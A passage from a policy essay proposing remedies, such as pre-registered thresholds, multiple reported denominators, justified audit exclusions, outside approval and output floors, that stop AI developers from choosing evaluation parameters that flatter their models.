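Until an outside body has the authority and knowledge to set the parameters, smaller changes would make it harder for developers to abuse the ones they choose themselves. The simplest is to fix the parameters before anyone knows the results. The EU's Code already requires this for risk tiers. A developer could do the same for any test by publishing, with a date, the questions it will ask, the formula and the pass mark. If OpenAI had explained before testing GPT-5.3-Codex that its misalignment rule applied only to models with long-range autonomy, critics could still have called the rule weak, but they could not have said that OpenAI limited it to suit the results.

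Early publication does not help much if the company already has a good idea of the result, as xAI presumably did when it set its limit on lying. A company can also announce many tests and emphasise the one that goes well. A model with a 20% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has an 89% chance of passing at least one. The developer therefore has to say in advance which test will determine whether the model passes.

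Reporting several denominators would make selective emphasis easier to spot. In the invented test of 2,000 prompts, the developer would publish all four figures, from 1% to 40%. Facebook could have given its estimate of how much hate speech it removed alongside the 97% that its software found first. This takes almost no extra work if the company already has the data. But if the company chooses the denominators, it may leave out the least flattering one, and if it publishes 50 figures, few people will find that one. An auditor or standards body could name two or three denominators that every developer must report.

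Additional denominators give no information about a system that the company never tested, so companies should also list the models, uses and time periods outside an audit and explain why they left them out. A New York employer would have to state that it used a hiring tool but gave the score only 30% of the weight, and an official could ask to see how recruiters used it. If the list is sensitive, the company could show the auditor the full list and publish only the number of exclusions of each kind.

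A developer's reasons for excluding systems from an audit can be false, but checking a sample of them takes fairly little work. If a developer excluded 200 internal systems and 20 of the exclusions were unjustified, an auditor who examined 30 at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one unjustified exclusion. Finding systems that the developer had left off the list altogether would require other evidence, such as computing records or interviews with staff.

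Outside approval would help when a company wants to change parameters it has already fixed. When JPMorgan's investment office switched risk models, an outside approver could have asked to see several months of figures from both the old and new models before allowing the new model's figures to count towards the limit. xAI could likewise have published scores for the same Grok model on both the original and modified honesty tests.

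Requiring approval would be a burden in a field where developers release new models every few weeks, and it might discourage improvements. To reduce the burden, a company could be free to tighten a rule immediately and need approval only to loosen it. People will sometimes disagree about whether a change tightens or loosens a rule. Anthropic called its April rewording of the research threshold a clarification, though the change made the extra duties less likely to apply. In a doubtful case, the company could report under both versions until the approver decided.

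The approver also needs the power to refuse. Anthropic's board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust on policy changes but does not need the Trust's consent. The independent board committees in the White House accord could approve changes to the minimum standards. That would be better than leaving the decision to the team that has to meet them, although the committees would still be part of the company's own board.

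A floor lets a company use its own method but limits how far the result can fall below that of an outside method. Bank regulators use an output floor of 72.5%. In the 2,000-prompt example, suppose an outside body's standard method gives the 3% rate on all prompts, and the developer reports 1% on a selection it considers more realistic. A floor at 72.5% of the standard rate would raise the reported figure to about 2.2%. The model would then fail a pass mark of 2% but still pass one of 5%.

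A floor based on an outside test is probably the strongest remedy for a biased metric, because it works even if nobody can prove bias. It is also the hardest to introduce, because it needs an outside test good enough to serve as the standard, and for many frontier risks none exists. A floor based on a poor test could penalise a developer whose own method was better, and would do little about systems outside the test's scope.

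| Remedy | Parameter it mainly protects | Outside authority needed? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix parameters before results | Threshold and metric | No | A company can choose a lenient rule early |
| Report several denominators | Metric | No, but useful for choosing them | Readers may not know which one matters |
| Give reasons for exclusions | Scope | Only to check the reasons | A company can omit a system from the list |
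| Outside approval of changes | All three | Yes | The original rule may already be weak |
| Floor under self-assessed results | Metric | Yes | It needs a sound outside test |

The six signatories could adopt the first three by 31 January without a new law, by publishing their minimum standards, the scope of the auditor's contract and a list of what the contract excludes. The exclusions deserve the most attention, because an auditor who dislikes the company's metric can calculate another from the same records, but cannot calculate anything for a system the contract does not cover.
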